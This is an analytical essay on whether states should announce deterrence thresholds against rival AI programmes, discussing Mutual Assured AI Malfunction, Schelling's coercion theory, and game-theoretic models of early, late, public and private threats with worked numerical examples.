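# Announcing red lines for AI programmes in advance: does it make competition between states safer?

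## What a deterrence threshold is and how it came to be proposed for AI

A deterrence threshold, or red line, is an act or level of capability that a state says or implies will make it intervene against a rival. Governments have long drawn such lines around territory and nuclear weapons programmes. Since 2025 strategists have argued over whether governments should also draw them around artificial intelligence (AI), so that a state seeking an overwhelming lead would know beforehand that its rivals meant to stop it. The best-known such proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), published in March 2025.

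In the week the proposal came out, its authors described the situation they had in mind in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. They supposed that China had overtaken the American laboratories and was about to build AI that could keep improving itself. The United States would be in danger, they wrote, whether or not Beijing could control the result, and might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on the data centres involved. They expected Chinese or Russian leaders to react in much the same way to an American lead.

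A year earlier in that story, American officials only suspect, from a few intercepted messages and a very large building site, that a Chinese laboratory plans to hand its research over to AI systems. The laboratory has not yet done so. The officials can announce at once what the United States would do if it did, hold the warning back until the laboratory is nearly ready, or say nothing and leave the Chinese to guess.

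### Deterring, compelling and striking first

Most of the vocabulary for such a decision comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who published *Arms and Influence* in 1966. In *Coercion Theory*, Biddle (2020) returns to that book to clarify terms that she thinks both soldiers and scholars have muddled. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep an adversary from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make an adversary do something, which includes stopping what it has already begun. Both are forms of coercion, which, unlike brute force, leaves the decision with the party under threat. If American officials warn the laboratory against handing its research to AI systems, they are deterring. If the handover has happened and they demand that the laboratory reverse it, they are compelling. If they wreck the computers, they are using brute force.

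Compellence is harder than deterrence. A demand to stop needs a deadline, since without one the target has no reason to act, and the deadline must leave enough time to comply. The target must also give way publicly, with some humiliation, whereas a state that has been deterred can claim it never meant to act. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. A comparable figure for deterrence is much harder to produce, because when nothing happens, an outsider cannot tell whether the threat was the reason.

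With AI, a warning meant as deterrence can easily become a demand to give something up without the sender realising it. A laboratory automates its work gradually, and by the time a rival objects, the laboratory may already have bought the chips, hired the staff and told its own government what to expect.

A deterrent threat can work by denial, which convinces the adversary that its venture will fail, or by punishment, which convinces it that the harm it suffers in response will outweigh the gains even if the venture succeeds. A state could threaten denial by promising to corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, or punishment by promising sanctions on the adversary's banks. A strike on a data centre would combine the two, since the owner would lose both the model and a great deal of expensive equipment.

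A threshold works only if the adversary believes both a threat and a promise. The threat's credibility, the belief that a state can and will carry it out, depends on how much that state seems to have at stake as well as on its strength. The United States was far stronger than North Vietnam in the 1960s and still failed to coerce it. The promise, called assurance, is that the threatening state will leave a rival alone if it stays below the threshold. A rival that expects to suffer either way has no reason to hold back. Biddle notes that this promise is easier to believe when the aim is deterrence, because no attack is under way yet. A government that has already sabotaged a laboratory will find it harder to convince a rival that the sabotage will stop if the work stops.

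The threat in the AI case is usually a threat to strike first, which can mean either a pre-emptive or a preventive attack. *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006), a RAND study of American policy after the attacks of September 2001, defines a pre-emptive attack as one that answers an enemy attack believed to be imminent. Its model case is Israel's strike on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. A preventive attack answers a more distant danger. The attacker would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the military balance to turn against it. Israel's bombing of the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq in 1981 was preventive. International law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive ones.

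By these definitions, an attack on an AI programme would nearly always be preventive, because the programme is not itself an attack, however much power it might later give a state. Some scholars had argued, for cases like Osirak, that a state may strike when it is about to lose its last chance to forestall a threat, even if the threat is not imminent. This is the legal argument that comes closest to covering an attack on an AI programme, but Mueller and colleagues reported that it had not been widely accepted.

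### What a government decides when it draws a line

The most obvious choice for a state setting a threshold is when to signal it. It can do so early, before its rival has committed itself to crossing the threshold, or late, once the rival is close to it or a crisis has begun. Theorists make a related distinction between general deterrence, the standing effort to keep an adversary from seriously considering a move, and immediate deterrence, the attempt to stop a particular move that looks imminent.

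The government must also decide who will hear the threat. A private message, through diplomats or intelligence services, lets both sides back down without others seeing. A public one exposes the leader to an audience cost, the penalty a leader suffers at home or abroad for making a threat and then not carrying it out. Governments sometimes want that exposure. In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. Schelling, whom Biddle quotes, read the resolution as strengthening an existing obligation as well as reporting it, because the United States could no longer back down without an intolerable loss of prestige.

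Thresholds also vary in how precisely they are worded. A precise threshold names the act and the response, while an ambiguous one leaves open where the line lies, what the response would be, or whether there would be one. A government may be exact about one of these and vague about another. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, is fairly clear that the line is an armed attack on a member, but it commits each ally only to such action as that ally deems necessary. Biddle thinks precision can matter greatly in compellence, while some vagueness is occasionally useful in deterrence.

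A government can combine these choices as it likes, for example by communicating a precise threshold early and in private, or a vague one late and in public. Even a government that announces nothing usually gives some indication of its threshold, because, as Schelling observed, the preparations that make a deterrent threat credible often reveal its object. If a rival discovers that a state has trained a unit to attack foreign data centres, it learns something about the threat without an announcement.

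### Three meanings of stability

Whether announcing red lines makes competition safer depends on what "safer" means, and the usual term, "stability", has no agreed definition. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, complains that governments are especially prone to using it without a clear meaning. The uses he reviews range from the absence of any incentive to fire nuclear weapons first to a world of peaceful and harmonious relations.

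Acton prefers a narrow definition of stability. He calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. The idea goes back to Schelling, who in 1960 described how the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" could push two states into war when relations were already strained. Similarly, an arms race is stable if neither side has reason to enlarge or improve its nuclear force for fear that an opponent could gain by striking first in a later crisis. Acton regards the two kinds of stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears attack may fire within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours, or spend years building more of them.

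Crisis stability and race stability both apply to AI, with data centres in place of missile silos. Crisis stability means that a confrontation over an AI programme does not turn into an attack. Race stability means that the competition does not speed up or become secret. A threshold also aims at restraint, meaning that rivals stay below it.

A policy can improve one of these and worsen another, as Acton's nuclear cases show. A state that disperses its mobile missiles during a crisis makes them harder to destroy, which should calm it down. But the other side may see the move as escalation, and dispersal raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch. The effects of fear can also be slow to appear. Early in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that during the previous summer's Berlin crisis the Americans had examined a plan for a nuclear first strike. Acton counts this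 among the reasons Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba.

The same could happen with AI. Even if a public threat of sabotage kept a laboratory from automating its research, its government might still harden the programme by protecting, dispersing or hiding it so that an attack would do less damage. A president who had made the threat on television would also find it harder to let a doubtful case pass. Restraint would have improved at the expense of the other two. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, finds a similar tension in nuclear policy between stability and coercion, both of which Schelling advocated and the United States pursued.

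### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* brought this body of thought to AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, divides their strategy into nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips and similar capabilities from spreading uncontrolled), competitiveness (not letting others reach superintelligence first) and deterrence. MAIM is the deterrence part, and in his reading the rest of the strategy depends on it.

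The reasoning starts with what rival states would fear. A state with sole possession of superintelligence might invent new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even find a way around their nuclear deterrents. No promise of peaceful use would reassure Russia or China. If the state lost control of its system, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Other powers would therefore have reason to act before the project succeeded, whichever outcome they thought more likely.

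States would also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI programme. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. They add that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They conclude that states, having both motive and means, will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone advises it. Their proposal is meant to make those threats more orderly.

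The main device is an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe measures that a state would take as it became more alarmed. The ladder starts with espionage, which intelligence agencies readily undertake. It then moves to covert operations that degrade training runs, cyberattacks that disable data centres and, near the top, physical strikes on the data centres. Escalating in steps would show how seriously a state took a rival's project and give the rival a chance to stop. Under the proposal, governments would make the ladder clear to one another in advance and tie the threat of sabotage to specific national security interests. The TIME article is blunter, saying the United States "must make clear" that any destabilising AI project by a rival will provoke retaliation.

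Hendrycks and Khoja's example of something worth deterring is what they call an intelligence recursion, or automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. They distinguish this from research in which AI merely assists people. They chose it because they think it is the most likely way for a small lead to become unassailable, and also a likely way for a developer to lose control of what it had built. If a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were engineering the next generation entirely on their own, they write, disruption would clearly be warranted. They reject artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a threshold because the term means too little to shape anyone's expectations.

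Hendrycks and Khoja leave open how exact the line should be. They treat precise red lines, deliberate ambiguity and continuing communication as separate tools, and MAIM uses all three. Governments could start with an ambiguous threshold and sharpen it through detailed talks about how each would respond to specific developments. With better verification, they could commit to earlier thresholds that left a wider margin of safety. If the talks failed, the rival would still learn, though later, from the first acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja do not say how much of this governments should do in public.

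Under the proposal, the defender should also show restraint. States should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and should accept transparency measures such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. These measures are meant to keep each side's projects visible and vulnerable to the other, in the hope of holding off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a system of deterrence that they can better verify.

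The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. Unlike MAD, which rested on retaliation, MAIM rests on a threat to act first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call such action pre-emption, though on the older definitions it is prevention. They also hold that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, so they would dispute that the saboteur is the aggressor. Mazarr, who opposes MAIM and prefers mutual restraint and resilience, says that it reverses the logic of MAD, because the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike.

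This changes what the two sides have to protect. Missile submarines helped to keep the nuclear peace because an enemy could not find them, but under MAIM a data centre that nobody can find or damage threatens the whole arrangement. It also matters less who carries out an attack, because a government that expects sabotage has reason to hesitate even if it could never identify the culprit. Defining the threshold, however, becomes much more important. Nobody needed to define a nuclear attack on a city for MAD to work, whereas MAIM requires governments to reach some common understanding of when research becomes a bid for dominance. That point may be difficult to observe from abroad, and Mazarr doubts that it will ever arrive as a single moment.

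## Theory: early warnings, late warnings and public commitment

Schelling began applying game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to foreign policy in the 1950s. Scholars have since used it to work out when threats between states succeed and when they end in war. Few of them were thinking of AI, but they studied questions that anyone who wants to deter an AI programme faces, beginning with why a state would attack a programme that has not yet harmed it when it could negotiate instead.

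### Why negotiation can fail

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there is normally a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach it. One of his answers is private information. Each state knows its own strength and determination better than its opponent does, and has reason to exaggerate both. Another is the commitment problem, in which the states understand each other perfectly and can see a good bargain, but neither can trust the other to keep it because no court or police force can enforce it.

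Preventive war is the clearest case of a commitment problem. A rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and it cannot credibly promise now that it won't. The declining state compares fighting now, at tolerable odds, with accepting whatever terms the rising state imposes later. If it expects to decline a lot and war would not be too damaging, it attacks. Fearon thought this motive was more common than fear of an imminent attack, and quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

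Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the decline has to be. Suppose that a war destroys a fraction *d* of everything in dispute, and that the rising state's chance of winning is about to go up by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what two states are competing for, and an AI programme would raise one state's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.9. If the other state fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning the remaining four fifths, which is worth 0.48 on average. If it waits, the rival can later demand the 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) it would expect to get by fighting, which leaves 0.28, so the other state does better to fight now. If the programme raised the rival's chance only to 0.6, waiting would leave the other state 0.52, and the two would stay at peace.

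On this formula, a war that destroys half the stakes or more is never worth starting, because a state's chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points. That is reassuring about full-scale war between nuclear powers, but much less so about sabotage, which is attractive because it destroys so little. If the fighting would destroy only a twentieth of the stakes, a shift of little more than five percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to justify it. The comparison is rough, because a war in Powell's model settles the dispute permanently and wrecking a data centre does not.

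The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell's general condition is that states fight when power shifts by more, in a single period, than they would together save by not fighting. He contrasts this with Fearon's result about territory that makes its owner stronger. One state can take such land from another bit by bit without provoking a war, because the loser is just willing to accept each demand. Fighting breaks out only when a single step, such as the loss of a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly, and in Powell's version that change has to be fairly large.

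An AI lead that grew in small steps would resemble the piecemeal case, and a rival might never find the right moment to object. A leap in capability after AI systems took over their own development would resemble the mountain pass. This theory therefore gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja for choosing to deter automated AI research, if they are right that it would lead to such a leap.

People who have applied these ideas to AI disagree about how large the shift in power would be. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks that a state which alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain a lead that nobody could check. It could then break any earlier promise with impunity, so he sees a strong self-interested case for attacking it beforehand. One of his readers, who had looked into the same question that year, put the chance of such a lead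 below 10 per cent, because the new weapons would probably not defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that preventive war over human-level AI is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to stop another state from gaining one, which is the aim of MAIM.

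In the standard model of preventive war, the rising state grows stronger regardless of any warning, perhaps because its economy is growing faster. A state can choose to stop its AI programme, however, so a threat can prevent the shift in power, and with it the reason for war, if the state hears the threat while stopping is still its better choice.

### The same threat at two dates

Schelling observed that it is harder to make an adversary stop than to keep it from starting, which a small numerical example can illustrate. Suppose a finished AI programme is worth 30 to the rival, and a successful attack would deprive it of the programme and inflict a further loss of 20. Let *c* be what the rival must still spend to finish, and *b* what it would lose by backing down, whether in prestige, contracts or support at home. The rival thinks the deterrer, the state that has set the threshold, will attack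 successfully with probability *p*.

If the rival goes on, it gets 30(1 − *p*) − 20*p* − *c* on average, or 30 − 50*p* − *c*. If it stops, it gets −*b*. It therefore goes on whenever

*p* < (30 − *c* + *b*)/50.

Early in the programme, the rival still has 10 to spend and has promised nothing, so it can stop without loss. Late in the programme, it has only 2 left to spend, and its leaders would lose 5 by giving up a programme they have already boasted about. The table compares the two dates, assuming the rival puts the chance of a successful attack at one half.

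| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Still to spend (*c*) | 10 | 2 |
| Cost of backing down (*b*) | 0 | 5 |
| Average payoff from going on, at *p* = 0.5 | −5 | 3 |
| Payoff from stopping | 0 | −5 |
| Rival goes on if *p* is below | 0.40 | 0.66 |

The rival stops if it hears the threat early and continues if it hears it late, although it believes the threat equally in both cases. The two limits differ by 0.26, of which 0.16 comes from the money the rival has already spent and 0.10 from the embarrassment of backing down. The money already spent matters because it leaves the rival with much less still to spend for the same prize, so continuing is not an example of the sunk-cost fallacy.

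This calculation assumes, among other things, that the threat is equally believable at both dates. A late threat may well be more believable, because the danger is plainer by then and the deterrer has had time to prepare its forces. If the rival puts the chance of a successful attack at 0.35 early on and 0.70 later, the early threat fails and the late one works. The early threat has an advantage of 26 percentage points, so the deterrer should wait only if the threat's credibility will grow by more than that.

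The result also depends on how much the rival values its programme. A government that expected its programme to bring lasting supremacy might value it at 60 or more. At 60, the early limit rises to about 0.63, and the rival ignores the early threat as well. The example also assumes that both sides would recognise stopping and that a failed attack does the rival no harm.

The calculation also assumes a rival that stops is safe. If the rival sees a 0.3 chance of suffering the same attack after stopping, its expected loss from stopping is 6. The early limit then rises from 0.40 to 0.52, so a threat that the rival believes with probability 0.5 no longer deters it. Assuring the rival that it will be safe if it stops therefore helps the deterrer here as much as a considerable increase in the credibility of its threat. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) argues similarly that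 leaders will accept a large political penalty for backing down today only if they expect the resulting peace to last.

### Public threats and audience costs

So far we have assumed that the rival believes the threat to some degree. A deterrer would like it to be believed more, but repeating it may not help. Fearon showed that in a simple bargaining model an announcement should have no effect if it has no consequences for the state making it, since a state would say whatever made its opponent most cautious, whether or not it meant to fight. In July 1914, for instance, German leaders discounted Russian warnings because they expected some bluster from St Petersburg. A threat is informative only if a less determined government would hesitate to make it.

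A leader can meet this condition by making the threat in public. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance. At each moment either leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. Each leader learns from the other's willingness to accept this growing cost. Once the crisis has begun, military strength that both sides could already see has no direct effect on who backs down. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Fearon therefore suggests that democracies can make their intentions clearer than dictatorships, a claim other scholars have since tested.

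The model also implies that a public crisis gets harder to leave the longer it lasts. A deterrer that waits until the last moment gains from this if only its own leader has made promises. If both leaders have made promises, each becomes more committed, and both become less likely to retreat peacefully.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon later distinguished two ways of making a threat costly. A leader who ties hands creates a cost that he or she incurs only after failing to carry out the threat, while a leader who sinks costs incurs them at the outset, whatever happens next. A president who promises on television to disable any laboratory that hands its research to AI systems is tying hands. A government that spends heavily on a unit able to disable such laboratories is, at least in part, sinking costs.

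The example can show the effect of tying hands. Suppose the rival doesn't know how much the deterrer would gain or lose by attacking, and considers every net value from −50 to 50 equally likely. Assume for simplicity that every attack succeeds. A deterrer that has made no public threat attacks only if the value is above zero, so the chance of an attack is 0.5. If its leader publicly threatens to attack and would lose 20 by backing down, the leader will attack whenever the value is above −20, and the chance rises to 0.7.

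A 0.7 probability of attack is just above the late limit of 0.66, so a public threat works at a date when a quiet one failed. But if one attack in ten would fail, the chance of a successful attack drops to 0.63 and the rival continues. The deterrer then attacks with a probability of 0.7, up from 0.5 without the public threat.

All of that added danger comes from governments that would rather not attack and do so only to avoid the consequences of backing down. In 2000 the political scientist Scott Sagan named this problem the commitment trap. He argued that American threats to answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons might deter such attacks, but if they failed, they could push a president into a nuclear response simply because the United States had threatened one. A threat to sabotage an AI programme works in the same way on a smaller scale.

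On these figures, the trap is worth risking only if the deterrer has waited too long for a quiet threat to work. In the late case, the rival would ignore a quiet threat, and the deterrer would attack with a probability of 0.5. A public threat lowers the overall chance of an attack if it stops the rival more than two times in seven. In the early case, a quiet threat is already enough, so making it public does nothing more to restrain the rival and exposes the deterrer to the trap if it has misjudged the rival.

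#### Why a half-hearted signal should not occur

A milder public statement can make war more likely without deterring the rival. Suppose the leader would lose only 10 by backing down from it. The chance of attack is then 0.6, still below the late limit, so the rival goes on. For a public threat to work in this example, the leader must stand to lose more than 16 by backing down.

Fearon reached a more general version of this conclusion. In the equilibria of his 1997 model, leaders either commit fully or keep quiet, because an opponent would take a weak signal as evidence that the leader did not care enough to send a strong one. They also do not bluff, in the sense of creating costs and then failing to respond to a challenge. In the numerical example three governments in ten would do that, because the example fixes the cost at 20 and lets every government make the threat, while Fearon's leaders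 choose how much to stake. The figure of 0.7 therefore measures only how far the threat binds the leader. If only the more determined governments threatened in public, the rival would also learn something about its opponent's resolve, and would put the chance of attack higher.

Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs, despite the greater risk of war. A leader who has tied their hands loses nothing if the rival complies, whereas money spent on forces is gone whether or not the rival complies.

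Real signals are seldom purely of one kind. Military mobilisation is the usual example of a sunk cost, but Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising also improves a state's chance of winning and so makes the state more willing to fight. Bluffing becomes possible again when his model includes both effects. Preparing to sabotage data centres would probably have both effects too, since breaking into a rival's computers takes money and makes an attack more likely to succeed. A rival that discovers the preparations cannot be sure whether the deterrer intends to attack or hopes that the preparations will be enough.

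Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost. Instalment costs come later, whether or not the threat is carried out, as with the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them by acting on the threat. Instalments matter particularly for an early threshold, which a government must maintain for years before the rival is likely to reach it. The rival has to guess whether later governments will keep bearing these costs, and Quek notes that some long-term commitments of this kind need tied hands to support them. In his experiments, small costs improved credibility only when they were reducible, which is a reason to avoid token gestures.

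But leaders may dislike tying their hands much more than Fearon's model suggests. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states value the freedom to stay out of what he calls the wrong war, and will usually give up some credibility to keep that freedom. By his account, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains wording that lets members judge for themselves whether to fight. He finds that governments prefer to sink costs, and that when they do tie their hands, they do it as loosely as they can.

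That last habit looks much like the half-hearted signalling that Fearon's model rules out. Reiter draws mainly on Cold War crises, which could have led to nuclear war, and governments might be less careful when threatening sabotage. If they are equally careful, a public threat against an AI programme would probably include enough qualifications to let the leader back out. The rival would expect this, so the deterrer could not count on raising the chance from 0.5 to 0.7.

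### Threats made in private

A further drawback of a public threat is that the rival's leader also has an audience at home, and would look weak for giving way. In the example, this raises *b*. If the late cost of backing down rose from 5 to 10, the rival's limit would rise to 0.76, and the threat that had just succeeded at 0.7 would fail.

In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) models threats in which both the sender and the target face domestic audiences. He finds that a private threat can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one, even though the target believes it less, because the target can give way without being punished at home. If a private late threat lets the rival stop without any political damage, the rival's limit falls to 0.56. A private threat believed at 0.6 would then stop it, where a public one believed at 0.7 did not. Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the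 Alaska boundary dispute of the early twentieth century, in which the United States pressed Britain privately.

A late threat can fail even when it is made privately. If the rival saw only a 0.5 probability that the threat would be carried out, the threat would still fail because the rival is so close to finishing. The same threat would succeed if made early, and in the example an early private warning is the least burdensome way to stop the programme. It leaves neither leader with a promise to defend in public. However, both governments must keep the exchange secret, possibly for years, and a leak would put them in the same position as if the threat had been made publicly.

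Fearon argues that an announcement conveys nothing if a state risks nothing by making it, which raises the question of why a rival should believe a private threat. One answer is reputation. A state caught bluffing will find it harder to make others believe its next threat, so it has some reason to be truthful even in private. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) offers another answer, based on how the threatened state may react. In its model, that state can arm, find new allies or strike first, whereas in most earlier models it can only give way or stand firm. Threatening a rival is therefore dangerous because it can make an enemy, and a government with little at stake would not take that risk merely to bluff.

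Trager's example is from 1876, when Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and very politely, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. No German leader had risked his reputation with the public at home, and the wording was too vague for anyone to catch Germany bluffing. Yet Russian officials afterwards expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. In Trager's simulations, diplomacy of this kind makes conflict less likely.

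### When an early warning backfires

The rival's reaction that makes a private threat believable can also defeat the threat's purpose. An early warning gives the rival time to harden its programme. Suppose that by spending a further 3, the rival can harden it enough to halve an attack's chance of success.

If the rival hardens, an early threat believed at 0.5 leaves only a 0.25 chance that the deterrer will attack and succeed. The rival then gets 30 − 12.5 − 10 − 3 = 4.5 by going on and 0 by stopping, so the warning that stopped it before no longer does. If the deterrer also ties its hands and the chance of attack is 0.7, hardening reduces the chance of a successful attack to 0.35. The rival would get −0.5 by going on, so it narrowly prefers to stop.

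With hardening available, the early threat succeeds only if the rival puts the chance of an attack above 0.68. That is slightly higher than the late limit of 0.66, so on these numbers hardening removes the advantage of warning early. Cheaper hardening would weaken the early threat further, and at a cost of 2 the rival would go on even under the public threat.

The result depends on how well hardening works, and on the assumption that a rival warned late has no time to harden. For the rival to continue despite the early threat, which it believes with probability 0.5, hardening that lowers its payoff by 3 must cut an attack's chance of success by about a third. If hardening cut the chance by only a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, the rival would still stop. Large data centres may be hard to protect that well, as advocates of MAIM say. But hardening keeps protecting the rival after the first threat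 has passed, and a rival that expected several confrontations would invest more in it.

The harm a warning does also depends on what the rival would have done without one. In this example, a rival that has decided to continue gains by hardening whenever it puts the chance of attack above 0.12. A government that already expects sabotage will therefore harden anyway, and a warning does little additional harm. A warning is most dangerous when the rival had hardly considered the possibility of sabotage. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that threats of sabotage are coming anyway, and rivals expect them, much of the damage to race stability will come from that expectation rather than from announcing a threshold.

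#### Why a determined state may say nothing

Hardening also affects whether the deterrer wants to give a warning. Suppose that stopping the programme is worth 100 to the deterrer and that attacking reduces its payoff by 25. If it attacks an unprepared rival without warning, it succeeds and gains 100 − 25 = 75. If it warns the rival and the rival gives way, it gains 100. If the rival hardens and goes on, an attack works only half the time and is worth 50 − 25 = 25 on average. The deterrer should therefore give a warning only if it thinks the probability that the rival will give way is greater than two-thirds.

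The states most willing to attack have the least reason to give warning. If a deterrer loses less by attacking, the rival must be even more likely to give way for a warning to be worthwhile. With losses of 10, a surprise attack is worth 90 and an attack on a hardened programme is worth 40, so the deterrer gains from warning only if it expects the rival to give way more than five times in six.

Trager found this in his model as well. A determined state may believe that its opponent is also determined but does not realise how determined the state itself is. A warning would probably lead the opponent to prepare, so the state keeps quiet and behaves as an indifferent one would. Sometimes the opponent would have given way if it had known, and the two fight a war that the state could have prevented by sending an honest warning. This reverses the pattern in most models of signalling, where weak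 states imitate strong ones.

A warning may also reveal how the attack would work. Fearon describes how Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. The Japanese had good reasons to think they were stronger than the Russians supposed, but the Russians had no reason to take their word for it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to succeed. A state that relies on cyberattack faces the same problem more acutely. It could prove that it can get into a laboratory's computers by showing how, but the laboratory would then fix the vulnerability.

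Powell explains how first-strike advantages can lead to war even when both sides are fully informed. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. This shifts power towards the opponent, as a rival's economic growth does in cases of preventive war, and if the advantage of striking first is large enough, no agreement can hold. Announcing a threshold carries some of this risk, because the deterring state gives up surprise for a chance that its rival will stop.

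Slantchev's model in *Feigning Weakness* is the closest formal match to the problem of hardening. One state makes a demand, and the other either accepts it or fights. If the second state fights, it must also decide whether to pay for extra forces, which in the model are worth the money only against a strong opponent. If the first state is strong, it therefore wants to look strong while bargaining but weak if war breaks out. Slantchev finds that a strong state will sometimes make the same modest demand a weak one would, accepting a worse bargain so that its enemy is less well armed if bargaining fails.

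Slantchev uses the model to explain why China hid more than 300,000 troops from the Americans in Korea in 1950, even though revealing them might have deterred the American advance. If the Americans had found out and advanced anyway, they could have bombed the troops before the battle began. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Slantchev's threatened state adds its forces only after bargaining has failed, while a state with an AI programme could start hardening it as soon as it heard the first warning. An early warning therefore puts the deterrer at a greater disadvantage than anything in his model.

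A rival therefore cannot safely take silence to mean that nobody will interfere, because a state that has sent no costly signal may be uninterested or may be preparing to attack. Slantchev adds that democracies could be at a serious disadvantage because they find it hard to conceal their resolve. A democracy that intended to act against an AI programme might reveal its intention through its budgets and legislative hearings. Its rival would then have time to harden the programme against attack, without having been told clearly what to avoid.

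## Theory: precise and ambiguous thresholds

A government that decides to warn a rival must also choose how much to tell it. In the timing example, the rival knew exactly which step would provoke an attack and was unsure only whether the attack would come and succeed. Real warnings usually leave more uncertain, sometimes on purpose.

### What a threat can leave open

Suppose the United States warns China about its AI programme. A president who says that no laboratory may automate its research "too far" leaves open where the line is. A president who defines the forbidden step exactly but promises only "serious consequences" leaves open what the response would be. If the president says only that the United States "reserves the right to act", China cannot tell whether it would respond at all.

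These doubts affect the rival's decision in different ways. If the rival does not know where the line is, each further step carries some chance of crossing it. If it suspects a bluff, it will think an attack less likely however far it goes. Doubt about the response makes the rival more careful only if it particularly fears the worst case, since equal odds of losing nothing or 40 give the same average loss as a certain loss of 20. But vagueness about the response does let the deterrer fit the punishment to the offence without breaking its word.

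In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives an example of a deliberately ambiguous threshold. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration announced that it might or might not respond to an attack on the island of Quemoy, depending on whether it judged the attack to be part of an assault on Formosa. He thought that more commitments are vague because nobody can define them in full than because a government chose to make them vague. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, and few could say beforehand how large an incursion would lead them to do so.

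A government may also be wrong about its own red line. Gould-Davies, who argues that the West worries too much about Russian red lines, observes that what states say, and even believe, they will not accept can change quickly. Even after a clear warning, a rival may therefore have to guess what the government will accept.

### Why precision helps

A rival cannot obey a rule it does not understand. If the line is vague, a laboratory might take a step that its managers believe is permitted, and its government would then see the resulting sabotage as unprovoked. Several works apply this reasoning to AI. One of them, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), lists clear red lines among the requirements for deterrence and adds that states must communicate them and be able to monitor them. Its example is a line against training a model that reaches some advanced level of skill in cyber operations.

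Precision also raises the audience cost of backing down, because a president who has named the exact act cannot easily pretend later that it has not happened. This makes the threat more believable but worsens the commitment trap.

Lines that stand out have a further advantage. Schelling called a solution a focal point if people can settle on it without discussion because it is more conspicuous than the alternatives. He thought the Soviet Union had once had this advantage in protecting its bloc, since one could almost draw a single closed curve on a globe around all the members. After Cuba became a distant and loosely attached member, belonging to the bloc was a matter of degree, and so was Moscow's obligation to defend each country in it.

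A line can be precise without being focal. A limit on the number of calculations in a training run is exact, but a model just above the limit differs very little from one just below it, and a government would struggle to explain why the difference justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's distinction between AI that assists researchers and AI that replaces them is more conspicuous but harder to define exactly, because a laboratory can replace its researchers one task at a time.

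### How rivals get round a line

When a government names what it will not tolerate, it appears to permit everything else. A rival can then plan to stop just short of the line, much as chipmakers have designed products to fit just under American export limits. The rival can also cross the line, betting that the government will not carry out its threat. In *When Redlines Fail*, written as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, Altman and Powers (2022) warn that an adversary can ignore a public red line, but they do not think the United States should stop drawing them.

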